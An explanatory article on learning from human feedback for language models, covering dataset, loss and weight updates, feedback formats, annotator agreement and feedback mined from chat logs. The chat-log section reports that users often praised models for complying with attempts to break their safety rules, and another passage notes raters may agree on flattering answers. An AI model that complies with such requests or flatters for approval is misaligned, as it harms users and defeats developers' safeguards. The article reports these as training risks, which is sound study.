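# Learning from human feedback for language models: changing the data, the loss or the weights

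## Where feedback can enter the training of a language model

A language model is a computer program that predicts text, one small piece at a time. Its developers first train it on a very large body of writing, then train it further to bring its answers closer to what people want. Much of this later training draws on human feedback, meaning any judgement, correction, comment or rule from a person that developers use to change the model. For example, a customer might click a thumbs-down, a lawyer might rewrite a paragraph, or a pharmacist might ask that the model never give a dose without its unit. Before a training program can use such feedback, someone has to turn it into a change to the examples the model trains on, to the quantity that training minimises, or to the numbers inside the model. Developers can often handle the same complaint in any of these ways, which differ in the resources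 they require and in their side effects.

### Tokens, probabilities and loss

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write an answer, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product:

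$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t} p_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights (also called parameters), the billions of numbers that determine its output.

Suppose a customer asks a shop's AI assistant how many days she has to claim a refund. The right answer is 30, but when the model reaches the number in its answer, it gives "60" a probability of 0.70, "30" a probability of 0.20 and "90" a probability of 0.10. (For simplicity, each number is one token and no other token has any chance.) The assistant gives a wrong deadline four times in five if it samples from these probabilities, and every time if it always picks the most likely token.

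Training uses a loss, a number that measures how badly the model is doing. For text, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If that token is "30", the refund model's loss on it is −ln 0.20, or about 1.61. If the model had given "30" a probability of 0.90, the loss would be about 0.11. The loss for the whole answer is the sum of the losses on its tokens.

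The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry for each weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. A training step moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\alpha\,\nabla_\theta L$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The same weights take part in a great many predictions, so a step that raises "30" for this customer's question can also shift answers to questions that nobody had in mind.

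Pretraining applies this procedure to a large general collection of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies it again, with the same loss, to a smaller set of prompts and example answers.

People often want a model to change in one respect and otherwise stay as it was, and for that they need a measure of how far it has moved. The usual one is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) between two probability distributions $p$ and $q$:

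$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal. Suppose training moved the refund model from 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 to 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The divergence of the new distribution from the old one is about 0.029. If training had instead swapped the probabilities of "60" and "30", the divergence would be about 0.63. The order of the two distributions matters, but only slightly in the first example, where the divergence of the old distribution from the new one is about 0.027.

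### Why imitating people differs from doing what they want

Supervised fine-tuning makes human-written text more probable, which is different from making good text more probable. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, OpenAI, 2020) gives several reasons why the two differ.

One fault is that the loss doesn't distinguish errors that matter from errors that don't. Suppose the example answer reads "Refunds are available within 30 days", and the model gives "available" and "30" a probability of 0.20 each because it favours "possible" and "60". Each token adds 1.61 to the loss, but only the error in the number of days would cost a customer money. *Human-in-the-loop* (Zelikman, 2023), a set of lecture notes from Stanford, describes the same fault as equal weight for factual and stylistic tokens.

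Minimizing the average loss also trains a model to reproduce errors in its data. Suppose the assistant had trained on ten help pages, of which seven gave an old refund deadline of 60 days, two gave the correct 30 and one gave 90. The average loss on those pages is lowest, at 0.80, when the model's probabilities match these frequencies: 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. A model that gave "30" a probability of 0.90 and the other two 0.05 each would serve customers far better, but its average loss would be 2.42. The assistant can therefore give the wrong refund deadline even when training has minimized the loss as intended.

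Stiennon and colleagues also pointed to a mismatch between training and use. In training, the model predicts each token from text that a person wrote, but in use it predicts from the tokens it has already generated, so an early mistake can lead to text unlike anything in the training examples.

In one experiment, researchers trained some models only to imitate the summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, and trained others further on people's choices between pairs of summaries. Human judges preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-weight model with this further training to the users' own summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an imitation-only model ten times the size. Some of the advantage came from length, since the models trained on choices wrote longer summaries, but correcting for this lowered their score against the users' summaries by only about five percentage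 points.

The same team found that its judges preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the reference summary in a widely used news dataset. They would therefore also prefer those sentences to the output of a model that imitated the references perfectly. *SLiC-HF* (2023), another paper on summarisation, concludes more generally that the quality of the references limits pure supervised learning. It adds that automatic scores such as ROUGE, which measure similarity to a reference text, can't detect when a summary is better than the reference.

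### Three places to intervene

One formula covers pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and most of the older machine learning that people call supervised:

$$\hat\theta=\underset{\theta\in\Theta}{\arg\min}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}L(x,y;\theta)$$

$D$ is the dataset of inputs $x$ paired with their desired outputs $y$. $L(x,y;\theta)$ is the loss on one pair under weights $\theta$. $\Theta$ is the set of weight settings allowed during training, and $\hat\theta$ is the setting in $\Theta$ with the lowest total loss over $D$. For the refund assistant, $x$ is the customer's question, $y$ is an example answer, and $\Theta$ normally contains every possible setting of the weights.

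*Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates* (Chen, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) sorts feedback updates by the part of this formula they change. A dataset update replaces $D$ with $D'$ by adding, removing or altering examples. A loss update replaces $L$ with $L'$, often by adding a penalty, so that $L'=L+\lambda R$, where $R$ measures how badly the model violates a desired property and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. A parameter-space update replaces $\Theta$ with $\Theta'$. It may narrow or enlarge the range of settings that training can reach, or fix the weights outright, in which case $\Theta'$ contains a single setting.

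The people giving feedback in their account are doctors, lawyers, officials and others who don't build models. Their feedback can concern particular inputs or outputs (observation-level) or how the model should behave across the whole task (domain-level). *Perspectives on incorporating expert feedback into model updates* (Chen, Bhatt and colleagues, 2023), the journal version of the review, illustrates the difference with a radiologist. She gives observation-level feedback when she draws a box around the fracture in each X-ray, and domain-level feedback when she describes the region that deserves attention in X-rays of this kind.

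The two levels and three kinds of update give six combinations. The examples below all come from the review, and most concern classifiers, which are models that sort cases into categories.

| | Dataset update | Loss update | Parameter-space update |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Domain-level feedback** | An expert says that rotating an image should not alter the prediction. The practitioner adds rotated copies of the images. | An expert wants fairer outcomes for a protected group. The practitioner adds a penalty that grows when the group gets fewer favourable predictions. | An expert changes the coefficients of a simple, transparent model by hand. |
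| **Observation-level feedback** | An expert labels new cases, and the practitioner adds them to the training set. | An expert says that mistakes on certain cases cost more. The practitioner raises the loss on those cases. | An expert supplies a further feature for each case, and a model with two inputs becomes a model with three. |

Practitioners can often act on the same feedback by changing the data, the loss or the weights. Chen and colleagues imagine a public official reviewing a model that predicts which project proposals will get funding. The official wants the odds of funding to rise with population. The practitioner can add or remove data points until the data follow this pattern, add a penalty to the loss for breaking it, or search only among weights that satisfy it.

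The three methods are easy to compare when the model is a weighted sum in which population has the coefficient $w$. Extra data will probably push $w$ above zero, but may not. A penalty such as $\lambda\max(0,-w)$ trades off the official's wish against the fit to the data, so if $\lambda$ is small, fitting the data can still make $w$ negative. Allowing only $w\ge 0$ ensures that the odds never fall as population grows, whatever the data contain, though they may not rise, since $w$ could be zero. This constraint takes one line to write for a weighted sum, but a language model has no single coefficient for a wish of this kind, and restricting its weights so that they obey a rule is a research problem.

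The journal version adds that if the expert cares only about performance on cases just like the training data, her feedback may add little, because ordinary training already aims at that. The refund assistant is already as good as it can be on questions whose answers came from the same ten help pages, but feedback is still useful because the customer wants something else.

### From classifiers to language models

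Chen and colleagues counted large language models within supervised learning, but they left reinforcement learning out of scope. In reinforcement learning the model produces its own answers, each answer receives a reward $R$, and training raises the expected reward

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\,[R(x,y)].$$

The answers $y$ now come from the current model and change as it changes, so there is no fixed set of pairs to sum over. Leaving out this case is a large omission for language models. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, fitted a reward to human choices and then used reinforcement learning against that reward, with a penalty on the KL divergence from the starting model, to produce the summaries of Reddit posts that people preferred.

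Stanford's course CS329X, which Diyi Yang teaches, applied the scheme to language. Zelikman's notes from an April 2023 lecture repeat the formula and add new examples, including a loss that lowers the probability of unwanted tokens. Yang warns in *Human in the Loop* that one rule from an expert can relabel more than ten thousand examples at once, so a careless rule does a lot of damage. A hundred individual labels, however, may have too little effect and leave the labeller's purpose open to misinterpretation. The course has since shifted from language processing in general to large language models. Yang's *Learning from Human Preferences* keeps the three kinds of update and presents reinforcement learning from human feedback alongside them. Stanford's autumn 2026 schedule still includes a lecture of that name.

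Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021) made a similar division before the taxonomy was published. In *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, they reviewed 15 studies in which people looked at explanations of a language-processing model's predictions and then helped to correct the model. They sorted the corrections into improving the training data, influencing the training process and adjusting the parameters directly. In one of the studies, crowdworkers saw which words a text classifier had relied on in ten predictions and marked the words that should not have mattered. The researchers used this feedback to update the dataset, deleting the marked words from the training data, and then retrained the classifier. It did better on new text after each of three rounds. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni found no study that tested which technique suits which task or model, and a year later Chen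 and colleagues still listed this as an open question.

### What feedback on the refund answer could look like

Yang's lectures list the forms that feedback can take, from labels to direct changes in a model's weights. Applied to the assistant that says "60", they might look like this:

- A reviewer labels the answer "incorrect", or a customer gives it one star out of five.
- A reviewer sees two answers, one with "60" and one with "30", and picks the one with "30".
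- An employee strikes out "60" and writes "30", or writes a new question about refunds with the right answer.
- A manager asks that the current policy page count for more in training than the old help pages.
- A customer writes: "That was the old deadline. It's 30 days now."
- A programmer writes a test that fails any answer on refunds without "30 days" in it.
- The legal department lays down a rule that the assistant must take every deadline from the current policy.
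- An engineer adds a penalty on "60" to the loss, or alters the weights that produce it.

The one-star rating is clearly observation-level feedback, and the legal department's rule is domain-level. The customer's comment is harder to classify because it is about one answer but applies to every customer who asks about refunds, however they word the question. Chen and colleagues leave this decision to the practitioner. If he treats the comment as observation-level, he may correct the answer to one phrasing of the question and leave the answers to other phrasings wrong.

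### Where the categories overlap

The columns overlap as well. Give each training example a weight $w_i$ of its own, so that training minimises

$$\sum_i w_i\,L(x_i,y_i;\theta).$$

Ordinary training sets every $w_i$ to 1. Setting one of them to 0 is equivalent to deleting that example, and setting it to 2 is equivalent to adding a second copy. So if the shop drops an old help page from the training data, it updates both the dataset and the loss. The literature understandably disagrees about how to classify reweighting. Chen and colleagues put it under the dataset, and Zelikman puts it under the loss.

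Adding a penalty to the loss is also closely related to restricting the weights. Suppose $\hat\theta$ minimises $L+\lambda R$, where $L$ is here the total loss, $R$ is the violation and $\lambda$ is above zero. No setting with an equal or smaller $R$ can have a lower $L$, because its sum would then be lower than that of $\hat\theta$. Training on $L$ alone, but only among settings whose violation is no greater than that of $\hat\theta$, could therefore have reached the same weights. Chen and colleagues make the more general point that different kinds of update for a given piece of feedback can be interchangeable and produce the same parameters.

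Some methods are hard to classify. A concept bottleneck model first predicts features that people can name, such as a bone spur in an X-ray, and then derives its answer from those features alone. Chen and colleagues class it as a loss update from observation-level feedback, whereas in the Stanford course it is a parameter-space update from domain-level feedback.

Recent systems deliberately combine the routes. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, start from logged conversations and split each user's message into separate points. Points that any correct answer would have to satisfy, such as factual corrections, go into the model's default behaviour. Optional refinements train a second component that decides when they apply, and unrelated requests do neither. The loss for corrections combines two KL divergences. One pulls the model towards the probabilities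 it would give if it could see the correction, and the other keeps it close to its original behaviour. Training changes only LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights, and leaves the original weights frozen. The feedback therefore selects the data and shapes the loss, while the adapters limit which weights can change. Chen and colleagues accept that one piece of feedback may alter several parts of the formula and advise considering each update individually. In an experiment, that means changing one of $D$, $L$ and $\Theta$ and keeping the other two fixed.

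## The forms human feedback takes

A practitioner can only make an update if the feedback contains enough information for it. *Bridging the Gap* (Fernandes et al., 2023), a survey of human feedback on generated text, gives the example of a program that translates the Portuguese for "The best food in the world is Portuguese" as "The worst food in the world are Portuguese". One reviewer might score this 0.7. Another might mark "worst" as a major accuracy error and "are" as a minor fluency error. The score takes less work to give, but an engineer who saw only the score wouldn't know that the translation had reversed the meaning or which word to change.

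### From a click to a rule

A person can label an answer by sorting it into a category such as "correct" or "incorrect", or give a demonstration by writing the answer herself. A demonstration takes longer and requires her to be able to do the task, but her text can go straight into the dataset for supervised fine-tuning.

Users can label an answer with one click, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Developers can add approved answers to the dataset, or use a loss that makes rejected answers less likely. A thumbs-down doesn't provide a better answer, so it can't supply a fine-tuning example by itself. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) points out that an optional click tends to reflect a stronger opinion than a reply to a direct request, so developers should consider how often a user clicks.

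A numerical score shows how good an answer is, and developers can use it as a reward or to decide how much weight to give an example. But the person scoring has to decide what a 3 means and apply that meaning consistently. Fernandes and colleagues warn that reducing a complicated text to one number can be an ill-defined task, and that scores may not distinguish between answers of similar quality.

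In a comparison, the reviewer reads two answers and picks the better one, so she doesn't need a rating scale. In a ranking, she puts several answers in order. Either kind of feedback can train a reward model (a model that learns from human judgements to score answers) or be used directly in the loss. Both give only relative judgements. If the assistant offers "60" and "90" and both deadlines are wrong, the reviewer has to pick one or call a tie, and the answer she picks would still be a bad example to train on.

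Editing an answer is more demanding, since the editor has to find the fault and know how to fix it. But it gives developers a faulty answer, a better one and the place where they differ. They can add the better answer to the dataset, treat the pair as a comparison, or apply a loss only to the changed words.

A written comment can add the cause of a fault and hint at how widely it applies. It takes a sentence or two, but a person or a program then has to interpret it. Metz and colleagues mention a simple method, a sentiment classifier that turns a comment into a reward of −1, 0 or +1. Such a classifier would probably reduce "That was the old deadline. It's 30 days now." to −1 and discard the number 30. Methods that keep the content can use it to create new examples or a loss.

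Rules and code cover many cases at once. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an expert says that everyone under 18 should get a negative label, and a practitioner can turn this into a function that labels any amount of data. Other rules can become a penalty in the loss or a restriction on the weights. Stating a rule exactly is hard, which Chen and colleagues suggest is one reason researchers have rarely asked non-technical experts for constraints. They add that some wishes, such as respect for social norms, cannot be stated precisely.

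Users also leave feedback in passing, such as by rephrasing a question or complaining in their next message. This takes no extra effort from them, but developers have to find such messages and work out what they refer to before using them in any update.

### How much one piece of feedback can contain

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a person can respond in $n$ ways, her response contains at most $\log_2 n$ bits.

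| Feedback | Possible responses | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | 2 | 1 bit |
| Comparison of two answers, no ties | 2 | 1 bit |
| Score from 1 to 5 | 5 | 2.3 bits |
| Ranking of four answers, no ties | 24 | 4.6 bits |
| Replacing one token in a 20-token answer, with a vocabulary of 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 19.9 bits |

A ranking of four answers gives six pairwise comparisons but less than six bits of information, because some comparisons follow from others. If A ranks above B and B ranks above C, then A must rank above C.

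Real feedback usually contains less information than these limits allow because people's responses are partly predictable. If users approve 95% of answers, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down contains only 0.29 bits on average. Most of the million possible edits would produce nonsense, so a sensible edit contains far less than 19.9 bits. Still, identifying the faulty token among twenty provides up to 4.3 bits of information that comparisons of whole answers don't provide directly. A comment can also locate the fault, and it has no fixed limit because it can be any length.

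None of this has any bearing on accuracy. An employee who wrongly changes "30" to "60" supplies as many bits, by this count, as one who makes the correct change. To allow for mistakes, suppose that either of two answers is equally likely to be the better one, and that a reviewer picks the better one with probability $p$. Her choice then contains

$$I=1+p\log_2 p+(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits about which answer is better. A reviewer who is always right supplies 1 bit, one who is right 80% of the time supplies about 0.28, and one who tosses a coin supplies none. A reviewer who is always wrong also supplies a full bit, because anyone who knew this could reverse her choices. A training program that took them at face value would learn the opposite of the truth.

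### How far people agree

In her lectures, Yang recommends comparisons over direct ratings, arguing that human ratings are noisy and miscalibrated. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) tested this fairly directly by collecting expert judgements of aesthetic quality in both forms. The researchers measured how closely each annotator's ordering matched the group's, on a scale where 1 means the same order. Agreement ranged from 0.777 to 0.923 with comparisons and from 0.714 to 0.870 with scores, so comparisons did better, but the ranges overlap a good deal. The annotators differed more strikingly in how they used the rating scale. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. Personal habits also affected the comparisons, as some annotators never declared a tie and others did so about a quarter of the time.

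Raw agreement can look better than it is. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, and two annotators came within one point of each other in 78% to 84% of cases. Two people choosing points at random would manage 52%. Researchers therefore often report kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate that chance would produce. If two reviewers agree on 80% of comparisons and chance alone would give 50%, kappa is 0.6.

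By this measure, ratings can do well when experts judge something narrow. Two experts in *What Users Cannot See* (2026) rated emotional-support answers and reached a kappa of 0.80 on how far the answers soothed the user and 0.69 on how far they reframed the problem. (The study used a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, and the uncertainty was wide: the second figure could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.39 to 0.85.)

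Comparisons vary just as much in reliability. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), which sought comparisons with a decidable answer, three annotators reached a kappa of 0.71 and agreed unanimously on 70 of 100 items. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) had three people compare answers in conversations about dementia care. Kappa was 0.78 for an easy pairing of models and 0.43 for a close one, where the raters' written reasons revealed different priorities. The format was the same for both pairings, so the difficulty of the choice can greatly affect reliability.

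People also disagree with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which concerns what assistants should do with their memories of a user, asked ten participants to repeat comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". The researchers then tested models only on the "much better" cases.

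For a rough estimate of the effect on a comparison, suppose each participant has a settled preference and reports it correctly with probability $p$, independently on each occasion. Two reports from the same participant then agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, which equals 0.68 when $p$ is 0.8. With that value of $p$, the formula above gives about 0.28 bits for the comparison, a little over a quarter of its limit.

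High agreement wouldn't prove that the feedback was right, however. Raters who all enjoy flattery will agree with each other about a flattering answer.

### Feedback in chat logs

Developers of chat assistants already have far more conversations than they could pay anyone to judge. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, read through the first 300 multi-turn conversations in a public collection called LMSYS-Chat-1M. Of the 223 that remained after they removed non-English and offensive ones, 77 contained feedback. They counted 101 cases of five kinds:

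- The user repeated or rephrased the request (37 cases).
- The user asked for clarification that the answer should have included (24).
- The user pointed out an error and said how to fix it (18).
- The user pointed out an error without saying how to fix it (13).
- The user praised or thanked the model (9).

Deciding whether a message contains feedback requires judgement, and two human annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.65. A language model did much worse. It flagged 134 passages, of which 58 matched the human annotation, and missed 43 that the human annotation included. The team then used the model to extract 173,859 pieces of feedback from the whole collection. At the same precision, more than half of these wouldn't match a human annotator's labels, though the team considered many of the false alarms debatable.

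After three models were fine-tuned on answers that had drawn praise, a human judge preferred their outputs to those of the original models 69% to 81.5% of the time. The original models had only been pretrained, so this comparison can't separate the value of the praise from the value of training on chat answers of any kind.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found feedback in more than half of the later user messages, most of it negative. In WildChat, a collection closer to everyday use, praise tended to follow good prompts. In the LMSYS collection, however, the prompts that led to praise were of lower quality than average, and many were attempts to get the model to break its safety rules, with users praising it when it complied. A developer who rewards every answer that gets a "thank you" could therefore reinforce some of the worst answers.

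Liu and colleagues then had a stronger model rewrite criticised answers, sometimes using the user's complaint and sometimes from scratch. Training on rewrites that used the complaint helped on a test of short questions but not on longer and more complex ones. For the LMSYS conversations, a reward model rated the rewrite that used the complaint higher than the other 48% of the time when the complaint was part of its input, and only 19% of the time when it wasn't.

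A year later, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, replied that the evaluation was at fault. They had a model plant errors in good answers, for example by swapping a name or reversing a condition, and write feedback on each error. A small model, Qwen3-8B, repaired 77.9% of the answers with the feedback and 42.7% without it. A larger model repaired 95.6% with it and 86.3% without it. They then took the cases the larger model had fixed only with feedback and asked another strong model which version was better. It picked the corrected answer just 54.6% of the time.

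On real conversations, feedback raised the repair rate from 26% to 53% for the small model and from 70% to 89% for the large one. These figures deserve less trust than those for the planted errors, because the model that scored the revisions agreed less with human annotators (a kappa of 0.24, against 0.81 for the planted errors). The scoring also favored feedback, since it was based on whether a revision addressed the user's message, which a reviser is more likely to do after reading that message.

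The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Don-Yehiya and colleagues showed that feedback helps a model revise its current answer, whereas Liu and colleagues asked whether training on such revisions improves later answers to other questions. Much feedback may not transfer to other questions. For example, if a user asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan, the model shouldn't make every later pasta recipe vegan. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to filter out such cases, it kept only 47.9% of the feedback as relevant to all users.

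*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that uses the user's next message to adjust the probability of each token in the previous answer. In one example, a user asks for "YES or NO" and complains when the model adds a sentence after "YES". The complaint shows which part of the answer was wrong, although the user never marks a word. After training on 14,000 real conversations that nobody had rated, Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a general test of answer quality, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. The four-billion-weight model in the same family gained 8.2 points on that test but lost 1.2 on a set of hard prompts.

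### Edits made in ordinary use

People who use a writing assistant often correct its draft before sending it, and their corrections are feedback that nobody had to request. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduces PRELUDE, a framework for learning from these edits. It measures the user's effort by edit distance, the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the draft into the final text. The goal is to keep the total low over many drafts.

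Edit distance is a poor guide to how much a fault matters. Changing "60" to "30" in the refund answer has a distance of 1, while turning a correct answer into bullet points could take dozens of changes. An edit also doesn't include the user's reason for making it. PRELUDE uses a language model to infer a likely preference behind each edit, such as "bullet points, brief", and adds it to the prompt for similar tasks later.

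With this method, both summaries and emails needed less editing than with any other method tested, but GPT-4 acted as the user. When asked only to edit a draft, GPT-4 made changes even if the draft already met the preference, so the researchers had to ask it first whether any edit was necessary. They did not test how well the method handles edits from real people, who may be hurried or inconsistent.

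### Three ways to classify feedback

PRELUDE changes only the prompt and leaves the weights frozen, so it falls outside the scheme of data, loss and weights. It does fit the framework of Fernandes and colleagues, which classifies feedback by its format, its objective (such as helpfulness or harmlessness), whether developers use it in training or while the model generates text, and whether they use it directly or through a model that imitates human judgements.

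The survey formally defines feedback as a function of an input and one or more outputs. It acknowledges that a single function can't represent two people who disagree. The definition also has no obvious way to include the legal department's rule on refund deadlines, because someone could write that rule before the assistant had produced any outputs. The survey sorts training methods into imitation, prediction of the feedback and reinforcement learning, but these categories don't separate a change to the loss from a restriction on the weights.

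Metz and colleagues object that the survey treats feedback formats only briefly and doesn't build them into a common framework. They reviewed 141 papers and identified nine dimensions of feedback. Three concern the person giving it: what she intends, whether her feedback is explicit, and whether she volunteers it or responds to a request. Three concern its target: whether she judges the behaviour alone or against something else, how abstract her feedback is, and whether she has observed the behaviour or imagined it. The last three are how long a stretch of behaviour the feedback covers, how finely graded its values are, and whether it comes alone or with other kinds of feedback.

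How abstract the feedback is roughly matches the split between observation-level and domain-level feedback, but other dimensions show differences that are lost when feedback is sorted by whether it changes the data, the loss or the weights. For example, an employee who changes "60" to "30" is reacting to an answer she has seen, while one who writes a new refund question and answer is imagining a case, yet both could lead to the same new training example.

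To describe feedback in this detail, Metz and colleagues translate it into rewards, so even a demonstration becomes a piece of behaviour with a reward of, say, 1. That suits reinforcement learning, but it doesn't help a practitioner decide whether to add the demonstration to the dataset or edit the weights. The scheme of Chen and colleagues addresses that decision, but its three kinds of update don't record how much work the feedback took or whether two experts would have agreed on it.

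### Which forms people prefer to give

According to Yang's lectures, feedback should be easy for people to give and usable by the model. One hypothesis is that laypeople prefer commenting to labeling, and labeling to adjusting the model, while experts may prefer the reverse.

Fernandes and colleagues cite studies from 2007, 2014 and 2021 for the view that people would rather give richer feedback than label, which supports only the first step of the order for laypeople. No user study seems to compare all three options or show that the order reverses for experts.

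"Expert" is also ambiguous here, since a radiologist who is an expert on fractures usually knows little about model weights. Chen and colleagues note that changing a model's parameters has traditionally required technical users, though easier interfaces now let some other experts edit simple models. If the order reverses, knowledge of machine learning is more likely to be the cause than knowledge of medicine or law. A proper test would show the same faulty answers to doctors, engineers and members of the public and let each choose how to respond. It would then train a model on the responses, because the form of feedback people like best may not be the one that improves the model most.

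## Relabelling, adding and editing training examples

An employee who changes "60" to "30" in the refund answer has produced a training example. The simplest way to use it is to pair the customer's question with the corrected answer, add the pair to the dataset and run supervised fine-tuning again. The loss and the set of allowed weights stay the same, so any change in the assistant comes from the data.

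### What one corrected answer does

A language model first computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_j=\frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Here $z_j$ is the score of token $j$. If $c$ is the correct token, the loss is $-\ln p_c$, and its gradient on each score is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j}=p_j-\mathbf{1}[j=c]$$

The last term is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. The table below shows the gradient for the refund example, where the loss on "30" is 1.61. The last column shows the effect of one step of size 1, applied directly to the scores.

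| Token | Probability before | Gradient on its score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "60" | 0.70 | +0.70 | 0.39 |
| "30" | 0.20 | −0.80 | 0.50 |
| "90" | 0.10 | +0.10 | 0.10 |

Training moves each score against its gradient, so this one label raises the score of the right answer and lowers the scores of both wrong ones, although nobody mentioned "60" or "90". The probability of "90" still rises slightly, from 0.100 to 0.102, because its score falls much less than that of "60". The updates also get smaller as the model improves. Once "30" has a probability of 0.90, the gradient on its score is only −0.10.

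In practice a training step changes weights, and the scores change as a result. In the last layer of a typical model, the score of token $j$ is the product of a weight vector $w_j$ and a list of numbers $h$ that represents the text so far. A step of size $\alpha$ on $w_j$ then changes the score of the same token after some other text, represented by $h'$, by

$$\Delta z'_j=-\alpha\,(p_j-\mathbf{1}[j=c])\;h\cdot h'$$

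If the two texts have similar representations, $h\cdot h'$ is large and the other text receives much the same correction. This helps when a second customer asks about refunds in different words, but it could make the model's answer wrong when she asks about exchanges, for which the deadline might be 60 days. The layers below also change, and the effects of those changes are harder to predict.

The gradient for a whole answer is the sum of the gradients from its tokens, and a token that the model already predicted with a probability of 0.98 contributes almost nothing. So if the employee keeps the model's sentence and changes only the number, most of the gradient comes from the number. If she writes a new answer in her own style, training also pushes the model towards her style. Minimal edits are therefore a fairly precise form of demonstration, at least when the rest of the answer was worth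 keeping.

Relabelling old examples can also require far fewer changes than adding new ones. If the shop corrected the seven help pages that still say 60 days, nine out of ten would have the right number, so the loss would be lowest when "30" has a probability of 0.90. If it left the old pages in place, the shop would have to add 70 correct pages to reach the same figure.

### Choosing which examples to write

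Reviewers can't correct everything, so developers have to decide which cases to show them. In active learning, the current model helps to make this choice. A common rule is to pick the inputs on which the model is least certain, measured by the entropy $-\sum_j p_j\log_2 p_j$. The refund question has an entropy of 1.16 bits. A question on which the model gives one answer a probability of 0.98 and two others 0.01 each has only 0.16 bits, so the refund question would go to a reviewer first. The rule misses confident errors. If the model gave "60" a probability of 0.98, it would be just as wrong, but the question would not be sent to a reviewer.

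A developer can avoid this by testing the model and writing examples where it does badly. Solaiman and Dennison (2021), in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, did so by hand with OpenAI's GPT-3. They chose eight sensitive categories, such as terrorism and physical and mental health, and wrote down the position the model should take on each. Then they wrote 80 questions. Seventy covered broad subjects such as housing policy, and ten targeted categories in which the model had been weak. A professional writer supplied answers of 40 to 340 words, which makes about 27,000 words at most. (An earlier attempt used answers by one of the researchers, and the model's output was no better than her drafts.)

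They fine-tuned models with 125 million to 175 billion weights on this set. To check whether good prose alone would help, they trained control models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia. Raters who didn't know which model had written an answer scored from 1 to 5 how well it matched the chosen position. The models trained on the 80 answers scored highest, and the largest models gained the most. The largest control model's toxicity score fell between those of the original model and the one trained on the 80 answers. Only 6 of the 40 test questions resembled a training question, so the training also improved answers on new subjects.

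The ratings improved, but less than the size of the dataset might suggest. In the examples that Solaiman and Dennison discuss, the average rating rose from 2.98 to 3.40 on sexual activity and from 3.26 to 3.47 on terrorism. The largest model stayed within one percentage point of its old accuracy on 12 of 18 capability tests, though 12 of the 18 scores went down. Fine-tuning replaced some stereotypes with others. For example, the original models produced an insult as a top description of Jewish people, which became "Intelligence" after fine-tuning.

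### Turning complaints into good answers

Users seldom write demonstrations, and few even rate replies: people talking to Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 clicked thumbs up or down on only 5–6% of its messages. Users do complain, but complaints make bad training targets. In *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade*, Shi, Dinan and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a chatbot directly on what users had said after bad replies. On new topics, the overlap between its replies and human-written ones fell from 15.3 to 13.7.

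Their own method, JUICER, turns each complaint into a better reply before training on it. They worked with a collection of about 39,000 chatbot replies that crowdworkers had judged, and hid most of the judgements to imitate real use. They kept ratings for 20% of the training replies, which included 1,376 corrections written by people, and kept all the complaints. The method then has four steps:

1. Train one model to predict whether a user was satisfied with a reply, and another to rewrite a bad reply with the help of the user's complaint.
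2. Use the satisfaction model to label the replies that have no rating.
3. For each bad reply with a usable complaint, generate 60 rewrites and keep the one that the satisfaction model scores highest. If it classifies all 60 as bad, skip the case.
4. Fine-tune the chatbot on the good replies and the rewrites.

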